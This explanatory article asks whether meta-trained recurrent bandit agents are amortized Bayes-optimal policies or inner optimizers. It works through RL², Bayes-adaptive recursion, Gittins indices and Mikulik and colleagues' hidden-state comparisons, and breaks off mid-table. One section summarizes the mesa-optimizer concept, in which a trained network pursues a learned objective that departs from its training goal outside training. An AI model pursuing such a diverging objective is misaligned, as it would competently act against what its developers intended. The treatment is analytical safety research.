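# Meta-trained agents: amortized Bayesian policies or inner optimizers?

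## What is a meta-trained agent, and what is in dispute?

A meta-trained agent is a neural network with memory that has been trained on many different tasks instead of one. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more. During *meta-training*, researchers draw each task at random from a *task distribution*, let the network play it for a while, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) so that it collects more reward over the whole period of play. After meta-training, they freeze the weights, but the network still improves at each new task as it plays. Researchers disagree about what kind of process inside the network produces this improvement.

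The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The left lever pays out with probability p₁ and the right with probability p₂, and the player knows neither number. After every round of 100 pulls, p₁ and p₂ are redrawn. Sticking with whichever lever pays first risks spending most of a round on the worse one, while splitting the pulls evenly wastes half of them. A meta-trained agent tries both levers for a while and then settles on the one that seems better. When the probabilities change, it starts over and may well settle on the other lever, even though its weights stay frozen throughout.

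### The training set-up

Two teams published the method for training such agents in November 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley and OpenAI called their version RL², for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Both teams used a recurrent network, which processes a task one step at a time and passes a set of activations from each step to the next. These activations, called the *hidden state*, are the network's only memory of the current task.

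The idea had a precedent in prediction problems. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had shown that a recurrent network with fixed weights could keep improving at new problems if it received the correct answer to the previous question along with each new one. In a bandit problem, the network receives only the result of the lever it pulled, which shows whether that lever gave a reward but not what the other lever would have given, so it also has to choose which lever to learn about.

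In Wang and colleagues' bandit experiment, each episode consisted of 100 pulls on one machine. At the start of each episode, the team drew p₁ and p₂ independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and reset the network's hidden state. Before each pull, the network received the last lever it had pulled, the resulting reward, and the number of the pull. It then produced a probability of choosing each lever. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 such episodes to raise the total reward. The team then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

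They scored the agent by its regret, the expected reward it lost by pulling the worse lever. If the two levers pay with probability 0.7 and 0.4, every pull of the second adds 0.3 to the regret. The agent did better than two well-known hand-designed methods: UCB, which pulls the lever with the highest optimistic estimate, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible guess of the odds and acts on it. It did worse than Gittins indices, the Bayes-optimal benchmark. The team tried 100 randomly chosen training settings, picked the best five on half of the test episodes, and averaged their scores on the other half. The results are therefore better evidence of what the recipe can produce than of how a typical run performs. When the team removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance, as expected, because a frozen network has no other way to find out which lever pays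 more.

Duan and colleagues use a more general setup in which each task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, fixed probabilities for what follows each action, and a rule for the rewards. The agent plays several episodes in the same MDP, and the whole series is called a *trial*, whereas Wang and colleagues use "trial" for a single pull. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its hidden state between episodes within a trial but loses it between trials. Training maximizes the expected discounted reward over the whole trial.

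That last choice makes exploration worthwhile. One of the team's tasks was a maze with a hidden target, where the agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. It had two attempts at each maze. Exploring in the first attempt lowered its score, but it could regain points in the second if it remembered the way. On 1,000 small mazes generated for the test, the average successful route fell from 52.4 steps in the first attempt to 39.1 in the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target had been and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights.

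On bandits, RL² came close to the Gittins benchmark and sometimes beat it. With 5 levers and 100 pulls, it collected 78.7 payouts on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins method, which the team had to approximate, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. To find out why, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins method directly, and it performed as well as the method itself. So this design can represent a strategy that good, and the shortfall seems to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

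### Two processes called learning

Much of the confusion about these agents comes from the word "learning", which researchers use for two different processes.

During meta-training, an ordinary training algorithm chosen by the programmers changes the network's weights over thousands of episodes. Within an episode, the network updates its own hidden state over a few pulls, with its weights fixed and no training algorithm involved. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the first process the outer loop and the second the inner loop, while Duan and colleagues speak of a "slow" algorithm and a "fast" one.

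Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write the frozen network as two functions:

- sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), which gives the new hidden state
- yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), which gives the output, here the probability of pulling each lever

The input xₜ contains the latest action and reward, and the weights determine both f and g. Together with a fixed starting state s₀, the two functions define a *state machine*, a device that moves from state to state as inputs arrive and whose output depends only on its current input and state. Suppose the left lever has just given a reward. The reward enters through x, g changes the hidden state, and on the next pull f gives the left lever a higher probability. An observer who saw only the pulls would say that the agent had learned something about the left lever, even though the weights, and therefore f and g,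 have not changed.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the training algorithm and the procedure it produces in the network need not be much alike. The training algorithm changes the weights in small steps, while the learned procedure can react to a single payout and explore in its own way, suited to the kind of task the network trained on. They describe this procedure as a full reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took a more deflationary view in a comment on Adam Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020). He argued that an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its choice has to base the choice on its history, so any well-trained agent would do this.

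### What the agent has to remember

Shah's point rests on *partial observability*. A task is partially observable if the agent cannot see, at a given moment, something that matters for its choice. In the bandit, it cannot see the odds, p₁ and p₂. The machine looks the same whether the left lever pays nine times in ten or one time in ten, and only the record of past pulls can help the agent tell the two cases apart. Every meta-training problem is partially observable, because the agent is not shown which task it has drawn.

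Before the first pull, the task distribution acts as the prior, and in this example every pair of odds is equally likely. After some pulls, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to the odds that fit the results. The *belief state* is the posterior over possible tasks given everything the agent has seen so far. With this uniform prior, if a lever has paid out s times and failed f times, the probability density of its odds p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and the expected value of p is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

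Suppose the left lever has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls and the agent has not yet tried the right one. The expected payout probability is 7/12, or about 0.58, for the left lever and 1/2 for the right. With one pull remaining, the agent should choose the left lever, but with 90 remaining it should try the right one, because there is a 5 in 12 chance that the right lever's true payout probability exceeds 0.58. A few disappointing pulls would lose little reward, while a better lever would increase the expected reward for the rest of the episode. A policy that accounts for the value of such discoveries when choosing an action is *Bayes-adaptive*. The *Bayes-optimal policy* does this so well that no other policy has a higher expected return when tasks come from the prior. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that when each task is an MDP, an optimal agent needs to know only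 the current state and its current belief about which task it is in.

The agent can store its belief as four whole numbers, the payouts and failures of each lever, instead of as a curve over all possible odds, because the belief can be worked out from these counts. A summary of the history that loses nothing needed for the best prediction or action is a *sufficient statistic*. The complete list of pulls is also sufficient, but it records their order, which the four counts leave out. The agent doesn't need the order, because a payout followed by a failure on the left lever supports the same conclusions as a failure followed by a payout. A sufficient statistic that keeps nothing unnecessary is *minimal*.

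The summary an agent needs depends on the task distribution. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on bandits with linked levers, where p₂ is always 1 − p₁. A failure on the left lever then gives the same information as a payout on the right one, so two numbers can replace the four. An agent suited to that distribution can learn about both levers while pulling only one.

The hidden state and the belief state are easy to confuse. The hidden state is the network's activations. In Wang's bandit experiments, these were the activations of 48 recurrent units. The belief state is a mathematical object that anyone can compute from the prior and the history without inspecting the network. Duan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their agent must act according to its "belief over which MDP it is currently in". This can be read loosely as a description of behavior, or strictly as a testable claim about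 what the activations encode.

### What makes a system an optimizer

The competing vocabulary comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to distinguish what a system is good for from what, if anything, it aims at. They call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches possible weights for those with a low error. A planning program that compares possible courses of action and picks the best also qualifies.

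A bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A human designer did the searching earlier, by going through possible shapes for one that would hold water. "Risks from Learned Optimization" puts an ordinary image classifier in the same class, because training has optimized it to make few errors but it does not in general optimize anything itself. The paper argues that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it actually runs, and that success at bringing about an outcome is not enough to establish it.

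Training might, however, produce a neural network that runs a search. There would then be two optimizers. The *base optimizer* is the training process, such as gradient descent, which selects the weights according to a base objective (in reinforcement learning, usually the expected return). The *mesa-optimizer* is the trained network, if it performs a search of its own. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta" and refers to the level below. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which the network ranks its options. Nobody writes it down; it is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training. "Mesa-optimizer" refers only to a type of algorithm and does not imply a separate agent inside the network.

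"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that the objective an agent learns can differ from the one it was trained on. Its example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Searching for doors and searching for red things would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned to search for red things would competently head for the wrong target.

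Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They say that this, along with the difficulty of seeing what a network computes, would make it hard to decide whether a given model is one. Evan Hubinger also called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The 2019 paper nevertheless describes the two meta-learning papers of 2016 as seemingly "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

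### Two readings of the bandit agent

On the Bayesian reading, the frozen agent responds to its past results and does not need to compare alternatives while it plays. Its hidden state encodes how often each lever has paid out or failed, and each new result updates these counts. Its weights map every combination of counts to a choice of lever. That mapping is hard to compute, because the value of what a pull might reveal depends on all the pulls still to come, but the agent learned it over thousands of training episodes and only has to apply it at run time. Statisticians call it *amortized inference* when a learned mapping replaces a fresh calculation for each case. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) develops the theory, including an argument that meta-training favors Bayes-optimal behavior, and describes the memory of such an agent as a state machine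 of sufficient statistics.

On the optimizer reading, the actor-critic algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for training is a base optimizer, and it has built a second optimizer into the network. As results come in, the network would form something like an estimate of what each lever will bring, compare the levers by that estimate, and revise its strategy towards the one that scores better. The internal estimate would then play the part of a mesa-objective. It would agree with real reward on the training tasks, because training selected it for that, and it might not agree elsewhere. The papers of 2016 invite this reading when they say that the network implements a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own, given that such algorithms, in their familiar form, are procedures for finding a better policy. (Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of planning, in a separate experiment that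 they call the two-step task.)

The main experimental study of the Bayesian reading is by Mikulik and colleagues. Its first author, Vladimir Mikulik, also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, so the two readings do not belong to separate camps. Besides examining the agents' behavior, the study compares their hidden states with the sufficient statistics of a Bayes-optimal player. It therefore addresses internal structure, which the 2019 definition depends on.

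## Why would training on many tasks produce a Bayes-optimal policy?

Meta-training scores a network by its average result over the task distribution. Ortega and colleagues show that the network with the best possible average responds to each history as a Bayesian would, with the task distribution as the prior. Their argument is easiest to follow for prediction, where the network's outputs do not affect what it observes next.

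### Predicting a coin

Suppose a program starts every episode by picking a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips that coin ten times. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability for heads. Its penalty is the *log-loss*, minus the logarithm (here in base 2) of the probability it gave to the side that came up. If the network gave heads a probability of 0.75, its penalty is 0.42 bits if the coin lands heads and 2 bits if it lands tails.

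Write θ for the task (here, the coin), τ for a whole sequence of observations, and π(τ) for the probability that the network gives to that sequence, which is the product of its predictions along the way. Training tries to minimize the expected loss:

E[loss] = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) [−log π(τ)]

The loss in square brackets depends on the sequence but not on the task that produced it. Summing over the tasks first therefore turns P(τ|θ) into P(τ), the overall probability of the sequence for someone who does not know the task. Adding and subtracting log P(τ) then splits the expected loss into two parts:

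E[loss] = −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) + Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ)/π(τ)]

The first sum is the entropy of the sequences. It does not contain π, so no change to the network can reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from P, which is never negative and equals zero only when π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence that can occur. The network with the lowest loss therefore gives every sequence its overall probability, which fixes its prediction at each step:

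π*(xₜ | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(xₜ | θ, past)

The best predictor is the *posterior predictive* distribution, which averages the outcome probabilities under each possible task, weighted by the posterior probability of that task. The weights change with every observation, so the predictor adapts within the episode even though nobody programmed an update into it.

For the coin, the uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a+b). After two heads the belief is Beta(3,1), so the best prediction is that a third head has probability 3/4.

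Counting episodes gives the same answer. Under a uniform prior, a third of all episodes open with two heads and a quarter open with three, so three quarters of the episodes that open with two heads continue with another. A network that outputs 0.75 at that point has an average loss of 0.811 bits, and one that outputs 0.9 has an average loss of 0.944. The difference of 0.133 bits is the KL divergence for that one prediction. Training doesn't require anyone to compute a posterior, because coins that favor heads are already overrepresented among the episodes that open with two heads. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

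### From predictions to actions

A bandit player's choices determine what it gets to see, so the argument needs another step. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over machines θ:

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | θ, π]

On a particular machine, the probability of a history is the product of the agent's probabilities of choosing each lever, π(aₜ | past), and the machine's probabilities of producing each result, P(rₜ | θ, aₜ). The agent chooses without knowing θ, so its factors are the same for every machine. Averaging over machines changes only the result probabilities, replacing each with the posterior predictive Σ_θ b(θ) P(rₜ | θ, aₜ), where b is the belief state just before the pull.

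A policy therefore earns the same average return whether a hidden machine produces the results or a single, fully known process draws each result from the current predictive distribution. The policy that earns the most on average over the tasks also earns the most in this one process. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied such processes as *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. Their states, called hyperstates, combine the ordinary state of the environment with a belief about how the environment works. The idea is much older than meta-training. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace it to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba.

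Because everything about the new process is known, ordinary planning theory applies to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value of being in state s with belief b as

V(s,b) = max_a { R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,b,a) V(s′,b′) }

Here R is the immediate reward, b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the transition to s′, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. In a bandit there is no s to keep track of, and the uncertainty is about the rewards themselves. With k pulls left, no discounting, and mᵢ for the expected payout of lever i under the current belief, the recursion becomes

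Vₖ(b) = max_i { mᵢ + mᵢ Vₖ₋₁(b after i pays) + (1 − mᵢ) Vₖ₋₁(b after i fails) }

with V₀ = 0. The formula contains no separate bonus for exploration. Information has value only because the agent makes its next choice after seeing the result.

### A bandit with two pulls left

Take two levers, each with a uniform prior. Lever A has paid out 5 times and failed 4 times, so the belief about it is Beta(6,5), with a mean of 6/11, or 0.545. The agent has never tried lever B, so the belief about it is still Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5. With one pull left, the agent should clearly choose A. With two pulls left, there are four cases to consider:

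| First pull | Result | Probability | Mean of A afterwards | Mean of B afterwards | Best second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | payout | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.667 | B, worth 0.667 |
| B | failure | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.333 | A, worth 0.545 |
| A | payout | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.5 | A, worth 0.583 |
| A | failure | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either, worth 0.5 |

Adding the expected payout of the first pull to that of the second gives the value of each plan:

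- B first: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.545) = 1.106
- A first: 0.545 + (0.545 × 0.583) + (0.455 × 0.5) = 1.091

The Bayes-optimal policy pulls B first, even though B has the lower mean. This lowers the expected payout of the first pull by 0.045 but raises that of the second from 0.545 to 0.606, because the agent can stay with B if it pays out and switch to A if it fails. If the agent starts with A, it can do no better than pulling A twice, because A is still the better lever after a payout and the two levers are equal after a failure.

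A simpler rule, known as certainty equivalence, is to replace each belief with its mean and act as if the mean were the truth. An agent following it would choose A here. Duff and Barto cite an objection from 1965 that if a good option looks poor at the outset, such an agent may never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

In this calculation, the belief changes when a lever pays or fails, but the choice of lever alone never changes it. Ortega and colleagues express this by treating past actions as *interventions*. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a value from outside a system, so the value carries no information about the system's hidden causes.

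Suppose a player faces one of two equally likely machines. On one, the left lever pays 90% of the time and the right lever 10%; on the other, the odds are reversed. An expert who knows which machine it is always pulls the better lever, so anyone who sees the expert pull left can conclude that left is better. An agent that doesn't know which machine it is learns nothing from its own choice to pull left, so its belief that left is better should stay at 50% until it sees the result, then drop to 10% if the pull fails. If the agent instead updated on its own action as though the expert had chosen it, it would become certain that left was better, and no number of failures could lower that certainty.

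Standard meta-training avoids this mistake because the agent generates its own episodes, and its choice probabilities cancel out of the posterior. The problem can arise when researchers train a network to imitate experts who know the task. For this case, Ortega and colleagues give a procedure in which the network picks the actions during training, and the expert only supplies the action the network should have picked. The trained agent then does Thompson sampling, meaning it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the expert would choose it.

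Such an agent uses the correct posterior but is still not Bayes-optimal. In the two-lever example, the probability that B is better than A is 5/11, so a Thompson sampler pulls B about 45% of the time with two pulls left. It would do the same with one pull left, when no later pull could benefit from exploration. To produce a Bayes-optimal policy, training has to maximize the return over the whole episode.

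### The cost of exact solutions and the Gittins index

With two levers and two possible results, each pull multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so after 20 pulls there are about 1.1 trillion. Many of these histories have the same counts of payouts and failures for each lever, and the recursion can treat them as one, which leaves only 1,771 combinations. But with 5 levers and 100 pulls, one of the settings in which Duan's team tested RL², about 4.3 trillion combinations remain even after merging.

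Problems with changing states are harder still. With only two states and two actions, Duff and Barto need four Beta distributions to describe the agent's uncertainty about what each action does in each state. They say the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon, a difficulty that Bellman called the "problem of the expanding grid". Better programming can make larger problems solvable in simple cases. *Optimal Policy for Bernoulli Bandits* (Pilarski, Pilarski and Varro, 2021) describes a way of organizing memory that makes exact solutions practical for long horizons or many levers when each pull either succeeds or fails.

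One class of bandit problems has an exact solution that takes much less computation. The solution, which Gittins published in 1979, calculates a number for each lever from that lever's own record and pulls the lever with the highest number. A well-known researcher reportedly said the bandit problem was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved" when a colleague asked what he would say if someone had solved it (Scully and Terenin, 2025, *The Gittins Index*).

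The number for a lever comes from comparing it with a safe lever that pays a fixed amount λ on every pull. If λ is small, the uncertain lever is worth trying, but if λ is large, the player should take the safe payment from the start. The *Gittins index* is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds it by repeatedly guessing λ, solving this two-lever problem, and halving the range of possible values. Calculating all 5,151 indices that a lever might need over 100 pulls took just over four minutes. Five levers with the same prior can share this table, whereas the full recursion covers trillions of combinations.

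The index is higher than the lever's mean when there is still something useful to learn. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry from Statistics.com, reproduces some of Gittins's values for a discount factor of 0.75. If we read these as values for Beta distributions, the index is 0.621 for Beta(1,1), 0.576 for Beta(2,2) and 0.555 for Beta(3,3). All three distributions have a mean of 0.5, so the index differs only because of how much evidence the player already has.

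Gittins's theorem requires an endless sequence of pulls in which each reward counts a fixed fraction less than the one before. Lattimore (2015) points out in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the theorem fails when the number of pulls is fixed and rewards are not discounted. Under Lattimore's definition of the index for a fixed horizon, A scores 0.559 and B scores 0.556 in the example above with two pulls left, so the index rule picks A, although starting with B is worth more. The rule does not account for the value a lever loses if the agent puts it off. If the agent leaves B until the last pull, it has no pulls left in which to use what it learns.

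Pilarski and colleagues compared common methods with the exact optimum. The Whittle index, a rule related to the Gittins index, performed close to the optimum, although up to 10% of its decisions were suboptimal. All the other methods they tested, including the Gittins index, did significantly worse than the optimum.

This matters for the 2016 experiments because a Gittins score only approximates the Bayes-optimal score in an undiscounted game of 100 pulls. RL² could therefore score slightly higher than the Gittins method with five levers without outperforming a Bayes-optimal player. Mikulik and colleagues also use Gittins indices as the optimum in their bandit tasks, which are discounted but end after 20 pulls. The indices are accurate there only to the extent that pulls after the 20th would have counted for little.

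### The conditions

The derivation identifies the best possible network. Whether a real training run produces it depends on several further conditions.

The architecture must be able to represent the optimal policy, and the hidden state must be large enough to hold the statistics that policy depends on. To predict ten coin flips, a network has to distinguish only 55 combinations of head and tail counts. But if the exact order of events matters, the number of histories it has to distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

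Training must also reach the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". This is especially demanding for agents that act, because they have to learn from episodes produced by their own, initially poor, policy, whereas a predictor receives the same sequences whatever it outputs. The differences an agent has to detect can also be small. In the example with two pulls left, exploring earns only 0.015 of a payout more than not exploring, and an algorithm that judged the two plans by their payouts alone would need thousands of visits to that situation to tell which was better. The same difficulty may explain why RL² fell short with 50 levers.

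A nearly perfect average score does not guarantee good responses to every history. The expected loss weights each history by how often it occurs, so a network can be badly wrong about a sequence that appears once in ten thousand episodes with almost no increase in its expected loss.

Finally, the test tasks must come from the training distribution, because the policy is optimal only for that prior. For example, a policy that is optimal for independent levers would explore inefficiently on the linked levers from Wang's experiments.

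### Behavior and memory

Mikulik and colleagues distinguish the claim that fully optimized agents behave Bayes-optimally from a "stronger, structural claim" that their memory tracks sufficient statistics. Under the conditions above, the derivation proves the claim about behavior for histories that can occur, but it implies little about memory.

The hidden state is the network's only memory of the task, so an optimal network cannot map two histories to the same hidden state if they require different outputs later. For example, the best prediction for the next coin flip is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after two heads and two tails. But another head would raise the prediction to 0.6 in the first case and to 0.571 in the second, so the network must give the two histories different hidden states if at least two flips remain. In this weak sense, the hidden state of an optimal network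 must be a sufficient statistic for the remaining outputs.

This argument doesn't determine how the network stores the information. The full sequence of flips would work as well as two counts. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not favor a minimal state machine, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different state machines.

Choosing an action can also require less information than making a prediction. Before the last pull of a bandit episode, an optimal agent only needs to know which lever has the higher expected payout, so it could already have discarded the counts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained agent's hidden state resembles a full belief state. Ortega and colleagues gave an early example, a small coin predictor whose memory states formed a lattice much like the grid of head and tail counts. Mikulik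 and colleagues later tested the idea systematically.

### Is the result trivial?

Meta-training optimizes a policy for average return over a task distribution, and a Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest average return over that distribution. The best outcome of the training is therefore a Bayes-optimal policy, so the claim that meta-training produces one can look true by definition.

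That much is close to a restatement, but the definition does not show how such a policy behaves. The recursion shows that it must adapt to the evidence and that it will sometimes choose a lever with a lower expected payout, even though training rewards only payouts. The derivation also explains how sampled episodes can replace calculations that may be impossible to do exactly. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that inferring beliefs and planning with them are generally intractable, but that a network can learn an approximation through meta-training. Where an exact solution is available, the theory makes predictions that a trained network can fail to match, such as an output of 0.75 after two heads or a pull of B before A.

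The more serious limitation is that the derivation concerns only inputs and outputs. One network might have learned to pull B in the two-lever example, while another might work through all four branches every time. Both would earn the same return. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update in the optimal network as amortized, but their proof does not rule out that the network also compares alternatives internally when choosing an action.

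## Do trained agents match Bayes-optimal agents in behavior and hidden state?

Researchers can check whether trained networks come close to the theoretical optimum only on tasks simple enough that the optimum can be calculated. Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 such tasks, and on all of them the trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The evidence that their hidden states also matched was more mixed, and it was much stronger for prediction tasks than for bandits.

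### The tasks and the networks

Ten of the tasks are prediction tasks. The network predicts flips of a biased coin in three of them, an outcome with three possible values in another three, and numbers from an exponential or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with one unknown parameter in the other four. The remaining four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian rewards. Every episode lasts 20 steps and has new hidden parameters.

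The team picked these distributions because a few numbers are enough to describe the belief, and each observation changes them by a simple rule. For a coin, the numbers are two counts. For a Gaussian with an unknown mean, they are a best guess m and a precision p, which grows as evidence accumulates. An observation x with precision τ changes them as follows:

m ← (pm + τx)/(p + τ), p ← p + τ

Suppose the agent starts with a guess of m = 0 and a precision of p = 1, and each observation has a precision of 1. An observation of 2 moves the guess halfway, to 1, and raises the precision to 2. If the next observation is 4, the guess moves only a third of the way, to 2, because it is now based on more evidence.

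The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory), recurrent networks with memory cells whose contents they can keep or overwrite. The hidden state, counting both cells and activations, had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, whereas two to four are enough for the Bayes-optimal agent. Layers only three units wide would in principle have been enough for prediction, but the smallest networks trained slowly and erratically, so the team used larger ones. The team trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, for 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits.

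### How closely the behavior matches

In the prediction tasks, the team showed both agents the same observations and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions at each step. It added up the 20 values and averaged the totals over 500 episodes:

d = average over episodes of Σₜ KL(Bayesian prediction ‖ network's prediction)

For a coin with a uniform prior, the median score of the ten networks fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 after. A program that always answered 0.5 would score about 2.7, assuming natural logarithms. A total of 0.006 is 0.0003 per prediction, about the penalty for predicting 0.512 when the Bayesian answer is 0.5. Across all ten prediction tasks, the trained networks had median scores between 0.001 and 0.066.

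This measure does not work for bandits, because two levers can be equally good, so there may be several optimal policies. The team therefore used the absolute difference between the two agents' average rewards. To reduce noise, it counted the expected reward of each chosen lever instead of the reward received.

With uniform priors on both levers, the difference from the benchmark fell from 0.109 before training to 0.005 after it. These figures appear to be averages per pull, because 0.109 would be far too small for a whole episode. Random play would collect 10 payouts in 20 pulls on average, and even a player who tries one lever once, then stays with it if it paid and switches for good if it didn't, would collect 11.6. If so, training reduced the difference from about 2.2 payouts per episode to 0.1. In the other three bandits, the difference after training was between 0.002 and 0.010.

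A network can make mistakes that barely change its average reward, though. In the earlier example with two pulls left, exploring raised the expected number of payouts by only 0.015. A network could make six mistakes of that size in every episode and still come within 0.1 payouts of the optimum.

### Is the benchmark exactly optimal?

The benchmark in the bandit tasks is only approximately Bayes-optimal, because Gittins indices are defined for an endless game and these episodes stop after 20 pulls. With the team's discount factor of 0.95, pulls after the 20th would account for 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the total weight in an endless game, so the cutoff is not negligible.

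On the last pull, for instance, a Bayes-optimal player prefers lever A, which has paid out 5 times and failed 4 times, to the untried lever B. The standard Gittins index doesn't depend on how many pulls are left, and at this discount it is still higher for B.

A finite-horizon version of the index, which accounts for the remaining pulls, comes closer to the optimum. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares it with the exact optimum for two levers and up to 70 pulls, and treats it as a more practical alternative. Lattimore also supports using it as an approximation for two levers, with theoretical and experimental results.

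The error in the benchmark is therefore probably small, but so are the differences the team measured. A difference of 0.005 per pull could come from the network, the benchmark or both, and because the team took absolute values, the published figures do not show which agent earned more. For the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, an exact benchmark would have taken little compute, since two levers and 20 pulls give only 10,626 combinations in total once histories with the same counts are merged.

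### Do separate training runs converge?

To rule out a single lucky run, the team saved copies of its ten networks throughout training and measured how far each one's behavior was from that of the others and from the Bayes-optimal agent. It then drew a two-dimensional map in which networks that behave alike lie close together. The runs took somewhat different paths early in training but then converged on the Bayes-optimal agent's behavior. The networks' behavior in different parts of the episode improved at different times during training.

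Mikulik and colleagues conclude that Bayes-optimal behavior is a *fixed point* of meta-training, meaning that further training would leave it unchanged. They got ten similar results per task, so luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for networks of this design on problems this small.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues, one reviewer did not find the convergence striking, since training rewards the optimal policy most, and was more surprised by how much training such simple functions needed. Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect a different outcome on such straightforward problems, and wanted the team to name rival hypotheses and design experiments to distinguish them.

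This objection applies less to the comparison of hidden states, because the theory doesn't specify how an optimal network stores information.

### When one state machine simulates another

The team borrowed its method for comparing hidden states from theoretical computer science. A state machine M *simulates* a machine N if there is a function φ that assigns a state of M to every state of N and meets two conditions:

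- Transitions: if both machines receive the same inputs, φ always maps the current state of N to the current state of M.
- Outputs: for any next input, N gives the same output in its state s as M gives in the state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, the team counts them as computationally equivalent.

Suppose a Bayesian predictor and a trained network have both seen a coin land heads, tails, heads. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian predictor's belief is now Beta(3,2), which gives the next flip a 0.6 probability of heads. The sequence tails, heads, heads leads to the same belief, so the Bayesian predictor is in the same state after both sequences. The network may be in a different hidden state after each sequence and still predict 0.6 both times.

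The Bayesian machine can simulate this network because φ can map both *a* and *b* to Beta(3,2), but the network cannot simulate the Bayesian machine because φ would have to map Beta(3,2) to a single hidden state. Mapping it to *a* would be wrong after tails, heads, heads, and mapping it to *b* would be wrong after heads, tails, heads. The two predictors could therefore fail the test in this direction even if they agreed on every flip.

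### From the definition to a measurement

Real hidden states are lists of decimal numbers that hardly ever match exactly, so the team measured how nearly each machine simulates the other:

1. It gave both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chose the levers, and the Bayesian agent updated its belief on the same pulls and rewards.
2. It reduced the network's state by *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. It kept only as many directions, or components, as there are numbers in the Bayesian state, and rescaled each to a variance of 1.
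3. It trained a small neural network on 500 episodes to translate the states of one agent into those of the other.
4. On 500 new episodes, it measured the *state dissimilarity*, the mean squared error between the translated states and the states that the second agent was really in. A translator that ignored its input and always gave the average state would score about 1.
5. It placed each translated state in the second agent and compared the resulting output with the first agent's output. This is the *output dissimilarity*, which uses KL divergence for predictions and reward differences for bandits.

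The team did this in both directions. When translating a Bayesian state into a network state, the translator supplies only two to four of the 64 or 512 components the network needs, so the team set the rest to their average values.

The following figures are for the coin and the bandit with uniform priors. All except the share of variance are medians over the ten networks.

| Measure | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Bandit, untrained | Bandit, trained |
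|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behavior | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Variance in the leading components | 98% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| State dissimilarity, network to Bayes | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
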